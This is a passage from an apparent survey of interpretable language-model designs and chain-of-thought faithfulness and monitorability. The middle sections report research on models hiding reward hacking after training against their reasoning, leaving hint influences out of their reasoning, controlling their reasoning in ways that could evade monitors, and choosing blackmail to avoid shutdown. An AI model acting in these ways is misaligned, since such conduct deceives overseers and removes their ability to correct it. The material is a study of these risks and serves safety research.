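Anchored directions and flags both require someone to decide in advance which concepts matter. Other designs make the model compute with separable parts, much like the features of a sparse autoencoder, and let training determine what each part represents.

*Codebook Features* (2023) replaces the output of a feedforward block or attention head with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list, called a codebook. Suppose the codebook has 10,000 vectors and the model may use eight at a time. A person can then describe the output by naming eight vectors, and any information those vectors don't capture is lost before the output is added to the hidden state. The model is trained both to make good predictions and to keep the combined vectors close to the original output. Nobody labels the vectors, so researchers have to work out their meanings afterwards. Gao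 and colleagues note that the tests covered only fairly small language models and a limited set of tasks.

*Backpack Language Models* (2023) divides the representation by word instead. Each word in the vocabulary has several sense vectors, which the model learns during training and which are the same in every sentence. A transformer reads the context and gives each sense a weight. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), which applies the design to Chinese characters, writes the result as

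o = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense ℓ of the j-th word and αₗⱼ is its weight. Multiplying o by the output weights gives the logits. For example, one sense of "bank" might add 3 points to the logit for "loan" per unit of weight. It would add 2.4 points with a weight of 0.8 in a sentence about mortgages, and 0.3 with a weight of 0.1 in a sentence about rivers. The weights can't be negative, so the context can strengthen or weaken a sense but never reverse its effect.

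An edit to a sense vector therefore applies everywhere the word occurs. For example, editing the senses of "MacBook" to associate it with HP changed the model's predictions in context to match. However, the model needed 46 million parameters for the sense vectors, on top of 124 million for the transformer, to predict text as well as an ordinary 124-million-parameter model. As with Steerling's concepts, a reader can see what each sense contributed to a prediction but not why the context gave it that weight.

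### Parity bottleneck layers

Storing a learned list of directions in every layer takes a lot of memory. In the larger of the two models in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), such lists would have raised the total from 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 billion. The researchers instead calculate the directions from a formula. They hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will lead a model to form interpretable features, provided it can use only a few at a time. The directions can therefore be fixed before training, and training determines what the model uses each one for.

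Most directions have a number written in binary. To calculate one coordinate of a direction, the model takes a fixed subset of the binary digits and counts the ones. If the count is even, the coordinate is 1/√d, and if it is odd, the coordinate is −1/√d, where d is the length of the hidden state. Feature 5, for instance, is 101 in binary. A coordinate that depends on the first and third digits has a count of two and is positive, while one that depends on the first and second digits has a count of one and is negative. Whether a count is even or odd is its parity, hence the name. Using subsets from the theory of error-correcting codes, Mack and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity of any two directions is never further from zero than

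2/√d + 1/d

In the larger model, where d is 2,048, this is less than 0.05.

The model searches the directions in levels so that it can choose among them quickly. The first d directions correspond to the individual numbers in the hidden state. In a three-level version of the smaller model, the bottleneck selects the 16 strongest of these 1,024 numbers. Each of the 16 is linked to 256 directions at the next level, so the model scores 4,096 candidates there instead of all 32,768. It keeps 32 of them, then searches the directions linked to those 32. It adds up the selected directions, each multiplied by its score, and passes the sum to the feedforward block in place of the full hidden state. Attention blocks still receive the full hidden state, because bottlenecks before attention made the features less interpretable.

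Mack and colleagues trained models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. They estimate that the larger one costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. They compared the parity features with sparse autoencoders trained on an ordinary model. On a test of how well a few features can detect known concepts, the parity features scored 0.80 and two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored 0.79 and 0.77. But on a test of how well a language model's descriptions of the features predicted their activity, the parity features scored 0.80 and the autoencoders 0.86 and 0.89. The second result probably matters more, because these features have no labels, so people depend on the descriptions, and because Korznikov and colleagues found that even random directions can do well at detecting concepts.

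The parity model needed fewer feature edits than the sparse autoencoders to change a specific answer, such as the pronoun after "The nurse said that", on all three tasks tested. Part of this advantage may come from how edits were counted. Replacing one active feature with another is a single edit in the parity model, but a sparse autoencoder needs one edit to switch the old feature off and another to switch the new one on.

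They also tested whether features could steer free writing towards a concept without ruining the prose. For each of 100 concepts, such as "religion" or "space", they found the features that were more active in texts about the concept than in other texts. They strengthened those features by varying amounts while the model continued 30 news openings. GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on relevance, meaning how far it had shifted towards the concept, and on fluency. Stronger steering usually raises relevance but lowers fluency, so the comparison shows how much fluency each method loses for a given gain in relevance.

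The parity model's fluency fell more slowly, and its relevance peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder. Mack and colleagues suggest that each later bottleneck discards some of the distortion that steering introduces. They steered the parity model at many layers and the ordinary model at only one because they found these choices worked best for each, so the gain may not come from the features alone. Both relevance scores are very low. On the judge's scale, 0.5 means very subtle hints of the concept, so an average of 0.23 suggests that most continuations had little to do with it.

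### What each design asks of the designer

| Method | Decisions before training | Labels during training | Work after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | Which concepts to place, and where | A few noisy labels per concept | None to find the chosen concepts |
| Fixed-position flags | Which topics to flag, and where | Topics for every text | None to find the chosen topics |
| Codebook features | Size and position of the codebooks | None | Describe the vectors |
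| Backpack models | Number of senses per word | None | Describe the senses |
| Parity bottleneck layers | Size of the feature set, number active, and links between levels | None | Describe the features |

Placing concepts in advance suits a designer who already knows what to control, but it can't reveal a problem nobody thought of, and it may become harder as the list of concepts grows. Fraser and Wielopolski expect the competing pulls and pushes to interfere with one another at some point, and they don't know how many concepts a model could take before its performance suffered. They also expect language to need a larger share of labelled examples than colours did. Ye and Cui could easily label all 50,000 of their texts because other language models had written them on assigned topics, but ordinary text doesn't come with such labels.

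The unsupervised designs only postpone some of this work. To steer the parity model towards "religion", the researchers still needed example texts with and without religion.

### Copies outside the chosen place

Putting a concept in a known place doesn't show that the model stores it nowhere else. z0u raises this problem for post-hoc methods. If a model stores a concept in several directions, a search may miss some of them, and suppressing the others may leave the concept usable. The problem also applies to anchoring. The terms that reserve a dimension for red keep other colours out of it, but they don't explicitly keep red out of the other dimensions.

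In the colour experiments, fixing the length of z at 1 largely prevents the network from keeping another copy of red elsewhere in z. If the first number is 1, all the others must be 0. If it were 0.9, the others could have a combined length of 0.44, which might be enough to identify red. The error after deletion was about what random guessing would give, so the network probably had no useful copy left. Even so, Fraser and Wielopolski warn that someone who inspected z before the rescaling might notice unusually small values for reds and detect that a concept was missing.

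A language model can't rely on the same geometry. Its hidden state at "dog" also has to carry grammar, tone and context, so it can't point entirely in one concept's direction. Attention can bring in information from other tokens, including the word itself if it appears in the prompt.

To look directly for copies, Ye and Cui trained probes to detect each topic from the hidden states at layer 10. The probes used all 3,072 numbers in the original model, but only the 3,056 outside the flags in the fine-tuned model. Finance served as a comparison because it had no flag.

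| Topic | Original model | Fine-tuned model, flags excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell more for every flagged topic than for finance, which supports the claim that training moved information into the flags. But much of the information remained outside them, as Ye and Cui acknowledge. A probe without access to the flags was still right about programming 93% of the time. These probes are linear, so they could also have missed copies of the information that were encoded nonlinearly.

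The model may not use a remaining copy of a concept. In the sample stories, it followed the flags when the researchers held them at fixed values in every layer, so fixing the flags may be enough to control a topic. This doesn't show that the model has lost the concept, because further training could teach it to use the copy again.

Parity bottlenecks have a similar gap. Everything the feedforward blocks receive has passed through the bottleneck, so, as Mack and colleagues say, no hidden channel can influence those blocks. But the attention blocks read the full hidden state, and the running total also reaches the output without passing through a bottleneck. Switching off a feature for one feedforward block therefore doesn't remove the information from the model.

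A more demanding test would be to delete a concept and then fine-tune the model on a few examples of it. If the model recovered the concept much faster than a similar model that had never learned it, a copy or some other trace probably survived the deletion.

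## Making the model write its intermediate steps

People can't read hidden states, so searching them for leftover copies of a concept is difficult. Some researchers prefer to have the model write its intermediate steps in a form people already use, such as ordinary sentences, program code, formal logic or claims with sources attached. These forms already have anchors, because English words have their usual meanings, a programming language has fixed rules, and a cited page exists whether or not the model understood it.

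The model writes its intermediate steps before it answers and reads them back as it continues, so they can affect the answer, though they don't always. Text that a second network decodes from hidden states doesn't affect the answer in this way, and an explanation given after the answer comes too late to do so.

### The case for reading a model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working on a problem. Models write one when a user asks them to think step by step. Developers reward reasoning models for correct final answers, and these models learn to write long chains of thought containing whatever helps them reach those answers.

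Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose having an automated monitor read the model's written reasoning and flag any sign that the model intends to misbehave. Developers could then block the action, replace it with a safer one or have a person review it.

Part of their argument comes from the structure of transformers. While a model computes one token, information only moves up through the layers, so a model with 48 layers can carry out at most 48 layers' worth of successive steps. Attention lets it look back at earlier tokens, but a result from layer 40 is still available only to layers above 40. To use that result in lower layers, the model has to write it as a token. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

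Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing down its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and they expect it to apply to many of the most dangerous tasks, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer. On easier tasks, a model may still write down its reasoning without needing to, which they call a propensity. A monitor can use that reasoning too, but the model could stop writing it down without losing any ability.

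Even the necessity argument guarantees only that some of the information is in the text. In principle, a model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. A model might also write only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its hidden states. Some harmful actions also take very little reasoning.

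In practice, models have often been surprisingly open in their reasoning, writing phrases like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, was very effective at spotting reward hacking from a stronger model's reasoning. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it.

Researchers now measure monitorability directly by giving a monitor the reasoning but not the final answer, as in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026). In an intervention test, researchers change something in the input that affects the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to find signs of that influence. A process test uses problems with known solution paths, such as physics questions that require particular theorems, and checks whether those steps appear in the reasoning. In an outcome-property test, the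 monitor predicts a property of the final response.

The score for an outcome-property test is the geometric mean of the monitor's true positive rate and true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of the responses with the property and correctly clears 40% of those without it scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A monitor that flags every response scores zero, because it clears none of those without the property.

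### Influences that models leave out

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a known influence on its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

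These rates are low, but a model hardly needs to reason to take a hint, so the test measures its tendency to think out loud rather than its need to. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on tasks with a flaw it could exploit. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. This result is more worrying for monitoring, since many monitors are meant to detect reward hacking.

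Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a similar hint test on 12 open reasoning models and compared their reasoning with the answers users see. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

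Someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of the hints. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case, referring to the hint in 93% of its reasoning but in none of its 819 answers. Models' answers acknowledged following a professor more often than using leaked information. Models mentioned the professor in both the reasoning and the answer 59% of the time, but mentioned leaked information only in the reasoning in 63% of cases.

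The table also makes written reasoning look far more complete than Chen and colleagues found. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion paper to Young's, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged hints 95.5% of the time, compared with 39% in the earlier experiment. Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring. Young counts a hint as acknowledged if the text contains one of a few keywords, including "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model could easily write for other reasons. A model could also mention the professor and then wrongly claim to have ignored the advice. Such cases would inflate the rate, while missed paraphrases, the reason Young considers keyword matching conservative, would lower it. Another of Young's studies found that changing the classifier can shift a measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage points. *Lie to Me* found that the ranking of models stayed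 stable between classifiers, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates.

Models also omit things when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that reach correct answers through plainly illogical steps without acknowledging it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a separate session, it flagged a step as clearly illogical in all 13 solutions with an error that people had confirmed. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But in the full set of 69 solutions, Claude also flagged 40 of the others, so it may have flagged steps too readily.

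### When training changes the wording

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that if developers try to improve a model's reasoning by penalising signs of bad intentions in it, the reasoning could become a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. Google later tested this warning by accident.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

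Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

The model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but the share of hacks it acknowledged fell much less, from 88.8% to 63.6%. So the model probably also became briefer or vaguer about many of the hacks it still mentioned. A monitor that understands paraphrases might have kept more of its accuracy than one that counts suspicious words.

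In a comparable Google run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model's discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in the other run, rather than long training alone. The model need not have planned to hide anything, because it can reduce a penalty on certain words by dropping them, whatever it does in its solution.

Other developers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Redwood Research says this was at least Anthropic's second such incident, and also points out that Anthropic's case for the model's safety didn't rely much on monitoring its reasoning.

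Leaving the reasoning out of the reward is only a partial solution. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't specifically encourage readable reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way, wrote reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to follow. Rewards for the answer can also change the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce both, so training a model to write agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too.

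A model might also be able to change its reasoning on request, which could help it evade a monitor. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any current model, although nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. It's unclear how much this control matters. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the type of control and the monitorability test.

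A change in architecture could weaken the necessity argument. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth can run its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token, so the number of layers no longer limits how many successive steps it can take without writing them down.

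### Replacing one sentence at a time

A monitor reads the whole chain of thought, but some sentences may have had no effect on the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test each sentence's effect. They go back to just before a sentence, have the model write a different one and finish from there, and check whether the model still tends to reach the same answer.

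In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so a quick calculation gives 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. For its first dozen sentences, the model was heading towards 20. In sentence 13, it started converting the number to decimal instead. This gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and the model eventually worked out why 20 was wrong.

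When the researchers restarted the model at different points, its chance of answering 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. That method misses the importance of sentence 13 because by then the model has chosen a better approach but hasn't done the calculation.

To score a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. In the second group, they keep only the runs where the replacement has a clearly different meaning, since a paraphrase would reveal little. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

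Σ q(a) · log [ q(a) / p(a) ]

where p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a with the original sentence, and q(a) is the share with a replacement. Suppose 60% of runs reach 19 and 40% reach 20 when the sentence is there, but only 10% reach 19 and 90% reach 20 when it isn't. The score is then 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.55.

The most influential sentences were usually ones that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps. Bogdan and colleagues call these "thought anchors", another sense of the word "anchor". Sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations mattered less, presumably because the model would have produced them anyway once it had a plan. Two methods based on attention gave broadly similar results, though their correlations with resampling were modest, at around 0.2. The main experiment covered only 20 chains of thought from one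 14-billion-parameter model on 10 mathematics problems.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The average chain of thought had 144 sentences, so testing each with 100 fresh runs requires about 14,400 completions for one answer.

A model may also return to an idea that researchers have removed. If they remove a plan from sentence 13 but the model writes it again in sentence 20, the answer will stay the same and the plan will seem unimportant. In a follow-up paper, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep replacing sentences until the idea no longer comes back. They count the replacements and then measure the effect on the answer.

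They applied this to a scenario in which a model can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The models' reasoning often included apparent motives, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but these lines disappeared after about one to four replacements, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail (scores of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more influence.

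Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival work more like rationalisations than causes of the blackmail. That seems right for the written sentences, but self-preservation could still be a motive. The model could represent it in hidden states after the sentence is removed, and the prompt that may have triggered it is still there. Even if the statements don't cause the blackmail, they can be useful warnings, because a monitor that flagged them would have caught it.

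Reasoning can also affect the answer while leaving out what influenced it. Macar and colleagues gave a model questions with a professor's wrong suggestion and selected 40 chains of thought that followed the suggestion without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the suggestion and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The suggestion seems to have biased many small choices in the reasoning. For example, models given a suggestion wrote "Wait", which usually signals rechecking earlier work, 30% less often.

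The model's answer in these cases depended on its written reasoning, so the reasoning would seem faithful in a test that only edits the text. But someone who read the reasoning would not learn that the professor's suggestion had led to the answer.

### Steps that a computer can run

Code makes at least one dependence certain. Suppose a bakery makes 12 trays of 8 rolls. It sells a quarter of them in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon, and someone asks how many are left. Instead of answering, a model can translate the problem into a program:

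```
rolls = 12 * 8
morning = rolls / 4
afternoon = (rolls - morning) / 2
left = rolls - morning - afternoon
```

An interpreter runs these lines and gets 96, 24, 36 and finally 36. The model does none of the arithmetic, so the answer comes only from the program, which makes this last step faithful by construction. If 12 is changed to 10, rerunning the program gives 30, as a reader can work out in advance.

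The translation has no such guarantee. If the model overlooked the words "of the rest", its third line might be

```
afternoon = rolls / 2
```

and the interpreter would return 24 without any sign of trouble. A person who compares the code with the question can find the mistake quickly here, but it would be much harder in a program of several hundred lines. The program also doesn't show how the model came up with it. A model could work out the answer in its hidden states and write code to match, or in the worst case write a single line that prints 36.

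Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) built a system on this principle in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A language model broke each question into smaller ones and translated them into a symbolic language, and an ordinary solver computed the answer. The language depended on the task, with Python for mathematics and a planning language for robot instructions, for instance. The system was more accurate than ordinary written reasoning on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with a relative gain of 6.3% on mathematical word problems and 21.4% on questions about family relationships. Making the last step faithful didn't reduce accuracy on most of these tasks, and it probably helped because the models of the time often made arithmetic mistakes.

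Formal logic works in the same way, with a theorem prover in place of the interpreter. The rule "Every nurse who works nights gets a bonus" becomes

∀x (Nurse(x) ∧ Nights(x) → Bonus(x))

which means that for any x, if x is a nurse and x works nights, x gets a bonus. Given only that Dana is a nurse, a prover will correctly refuse to conclude that Dana gets a bonus. If the model left out Nights(x) when it translated the rule, the prover would reach that conclusion with a perfectly valid proof.

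Many questions are hard to translate into code or logic. For example, judging whether a person could plausibly have done something may require background knowledge that nobody has written down as rules. *FLARE* (Arakelyan and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the 2023 system, relaxes the approach for such questions. The model still writes a logic program, but it simulates running the program instead of passing it to a solver, and can fill in missing knowledge while doing so. FLARE achieved the best results on 7 of 9 reasoning benchmarks. However, simulation gives up the guarantee that made the original system attractive, because the model can depart from its own program. Researchers therefore have to measure how closely the simulated run follows the code, as they would for any other written reasoning.

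### Sources for each sentence

For a factual question, a useful intermediate step may be a passage from a document. A system searches a collection for relevant passages, gives them to the model with the question, and has the model cite a passage for each sentence of its answer. The citation grounds the sentence in a source the reader can check.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced a common way to score this. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checks each sentence against all the passages it cites, taken together. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to full support. A citation counts if its sentence is fully supported and either its passage supports the sentence alone or the other cited passages wouldn't be enough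 without it.

An answer might have four sentences and five citations, with two citations on the first sentence and one on each of the others. If the cited passages support only the first three sentences, recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If one of the first sentence's citations is also irrelevant, precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%, because that citation and the one on the fourth sentence don't count. Without the precision score, a model could do well by adding a citation to every passage it had received to the end of every sentence.

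Neither score tests whether the model used the passage. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. A model that learned the answer in training could write "Canberra" from memory, then find a passage that mentions Canberra and cite it. The citation would get full marks even though the model would have given the same answer without the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense.

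Removing the passage and asking again would test whether the model used it. If the answer changes, the model probably depended on the passage. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have used its memory or another passage containing the same fact. Changing the passage to name the wrong capital might be a better test, though a model that rightly rejected the false claim would then look unfaithful.

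Whether the model relied on the page it cites matters more for some purposes than for others. Someone who only wants to know whether Canberra is Australia's capital can check the page, just as a user of Steerling-8B can check the similar passages it retrieves from its training text. But an auditor who wants to predict how the model will answer once the page is out of date needs to know whether the model relied on it.

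### Choosing key words before the rest

Most language models write from left to right, so their reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first. Diffusion language models such as Steerling-8B don't have to write in that order. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found a diffusion version of Google's Gemma about as monitorable as the ordinary one, even though writing out of order could have made its reasoning harder to follow. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long texts in blocks and completes the blocks in order.

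Qu, Huang and Zanette (2026), in *Anchors Enhance Controllability and Reasoning of Diffusion Language Models*, use this flexibility to control the output. In their system, AnchorDLM, a small separate model reads the question and writes a short fragment of the answer along with the position where it should go. The system places the fragment there and masks every other token. The diffusion model then fills in the rest, using the fragment as context for the words on both sides. (They call the fragment an anchor, but it guides the text rather than fixing what part of a representation means.)

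In one programming problem, the diffusion model had to count distinct pairs of numbers, ignoring order. It counted (1, 2) and (2, 1) as different pairs and failed. When it started from a fragment about the reasoning, it sorted each pair before looking it up and got the right count.

To train the small model, Qu and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite correct answers in a desired style and pick out a distinctive fragment from each. The small model learned to produce similar fragments from the questions alone. It then wrote eight fragments per question, and the diffusion model, which stayed fixed throughout, completed each one. Further training favoured fragments that led to correct answers in the desired style.

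Qu and colleagues explain why this can work with Bayes' rule. Under idealised assumptions about how the diffusion model samples text,

P(success | fragment) = P(success) · P(fragment | success) / P(fragment)

where success means that an output is correct and meets the style requirement. Suppose 20% of outputs succeed without help. If a particular fragment occurs at its position in 30% of successful outputs but in only 10% of all outputs, starting from it raises the success rate to 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.1, or 60%. A fragment that is just as common in failures wouldn't help at all.

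The AnchorDLM experiments tested five diffusion models on requirements such as writing mathematics mostly in formulas, reasoning backwards from the goal, and mixing comments into code. The score was the geometric mean of how well the output met the requirement and how well the model did the task. On school mathematics problems with the formula requirement, the LLaDA-8B-Base model scored 8.0 with an instruction in the prompt, 38.6 with the best competing method, which uses fixed templates, and 69.3 with AnchorDLM. Across all 30 combinations of model and requirement, AnchorDLM beat the strongest alternative by an average of 11.30 points.

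The fragments made up only about 4% to 11% of the output on average, so AnchorDLM wasn't simply writing the answers itself. Moving the same fragment earlier lowered the success rate on programming problems by up to 30.5 percentage points.

Some of the 11.30 points probably come from training the small model directly on the requirements, since the fixed templates and written instructions were not trained on them. When Qu and colleagues trained the small model to improve accuracy instead, the average gain over the best alternative was only 0.91 points. The requirements were also mostly about style and structure, so the results don't show whether a fragment could correct a model's false belief.

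AnchorDLM offers more control than transparency. A person can read the fragment, replace it, and run the diffusion model again to see what changes. But another language model generates the fragment, and the diffusion model generates the other 90% or so of the text from it. Both models do this through hidden states that a person can't read directly.

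## Whether predictions depend on the named concepts

A readable stage between input and output is of little use if the model makes its predictions some other way. When a model writes code for an interpreter to run, the result can only come from the program. Steerling-8B's concept layer provides no such guarantee. Every logit is an exact sum of contributions, but some of those come from unnamed concepts and from the residual, and the model could predict mostly through them.

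### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. The table states each condition as a test of a "football" concept.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | Does the football variable take part in computing the output? |
| Agreement | Does switching football off change a logit by the amount the explanation predicts? |
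| Validity | Did training prepare the model for this kind of edit? |
| Interpretation | Does "football" accurately describe what the variable carries? |
| Coverage | Do the concepts together account for at least a chosen share of the prediction? |

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern what a variable does, regardless of its name. A variable called "football" could meet all three criteria even if it responded to recipes. Interpretation requires the name to match what the variable responds to, and coverage rules out a model whose concepts are accurately named but hardly affect the output.

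The definition doesn't specify how much error to allow when predicting an edit's effect, or what share of the model's prediction must come from the concepts. The allowed error can be zero for Steerling, because it computes its logits linearly from the concepts. The required share has no natural value, so a model whose concepts supply 88% of a prediction meets the definition if the threshold is 80% but not if it is 90%. Madsen and colleagues also require an explicit figure for the share that no concept explains.

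### When a score carries more than its label

Suppose a classifier reads sports articles and gives "sports" a score of 0.90 when the writer is a man and 0.91 when the writer is a woman. A person who looks at the scores will conclude that both articles are about sports, which is true. But the final layer can magnify the difference. If it computes

100 × score − 90.5

it gets −0.5 for men and +0.5 for women, and so it can predict the writer's sex from a concept called "sports".

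This is the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. Madsen and colleagues note that agreement doesn't rule it out. Raising the score from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 1 to the result, as expected from its weight of 100, and only the label is incomplete.

A penalty for wrong concept scores does little to prevent such a small shift. If "sports" is on the label, a score of 0.90 gives a loss of −ln 0.90, or 0.105, and a score of 0.91 gives 0.094, a difference of 0.011. Steerling's concept loss averages over 33,732 concepts, which shrinks the difference to about 0.0000003. If a model gives "he" and "she" equal probability as the next pronoun, its loss at that token is 0.69, and information that identifies the right pronoun would remove nearly all of it. Averaged over a passage with 75 masked tokens, that reduction is still about 0.009, or roughly 28,000 times the change in concept loss caused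 by the leak.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this particular leak, since 0.90 and 0.91 both become 1, but it would also discard real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.6 for an article that is partly about sports. Koh and colleagues' separate training also helps, because a final layer trained only on zeros and ones is not trained to magnify the second decimal place. Steerling loses this protection once the correct labels are phased out.

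### Whether the list is long enough

Models have more reason to leak when the list of concepts is too short for the task. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, write the underlying assumption as

y ⊥ x | c

Here x is the input, c the concepts and y the label. The formula means that once the concepts are known, the original input adds no information about the label. A list of concepts that satisfies it is complete. If the list is incomplete, either the missing information is lost and accuracy falls, or the concept scores carry it in a form their labels don't describe.

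A classifier for restaurant reviews might have only two concepts, "overpriced" and "amazing flavors". Suppose 100 reviews contain both, and 60 are positive and 40 are negative, mostly because of rude staff. A classifier that receives only a yes or no for each concept must give all 100 reviews the same label, so it can be right at most 60% of the time, by calling them all positive. If a trained model with the same two concepts gets 85% of new reviews like these right, the other 25 percentage points must come from information in its concept scores beyond yes and no.

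Comparing accuracy on correct yes-or-no labels with accuracy on the model's own scores therefore gives a simple measure of leakage, though it probably overstates the problem. A score of 0.95 for "overpriced" might reflect a furious complaint and 0.6 a mild one, and most people would accept that strength as part of the label's meaning. If the scores instead reflect whether the staff were rude, the label is misleading.

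Adding "rude staff" to the list would help in this case. Knab and colleagues point out that a longer list or a more complex final layer can recover accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret. A complete list isn't feasible for a language model. The concepts have to determine the next word, including the choice between "a" and "the", but Steerling's named concepts mostly describe topics, and some describe tone.

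The unknown concepts and the residual can carry this missing information. A model that can record the writer's sex in an unknown concept is less likely to encode it in "sports", but more of each prediction then depends on parts without names. A designer who removes those parts to raise the named share makes leakage more likely, so a high named share is a good sign only if the labels are still accurate.

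### A sum that can't come out wrong

The residual was a late addition to the published design. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a concept layer without one. Their model computed its logits from

h̄ = k̂ + û

where k̂ is the contribution of the known concepts and û that of the unknown ones. The post describes this as cutting the direct path from the hidden state to the logits, so that "every prediction must go through concepts". With this formula, anything the concepts miss is lost before the output.

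The version of Steerling-8B that Guide Labs released two months later adds the residual ε, which is the original hidden state h minus the two concept parts. Substituting it into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

The concepts cancel, so the output weights receive the original hidden state, as Madsen and colleagues state in an appendix. If the residual is complete, the language modelling loss is therefore the same whether the concepts are accurate, poor or random.

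Something else has to make the concepts matter during training. Random deletion of part of the residual is one such pressure. In the usual form of this technique, called dropout, each number is deleted with probability p and the surviving numbers are divided by 1 − p, which keeps the average unchanged. A number of size ε then varies from one training step to the next with variance

ε² · p / (1 − p)

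If a number in the residual is 2, the variance is 0.44 at the 10% rate that Madsen and colleagues used for most of training and 1.71 at the 30% rate they used later. A large residual makes the model's output unreliable, so training tends to shrink it. The reconstruction loss also makes the residual smaller, by training the unknown concepts to represent whatever the known ones leave out.

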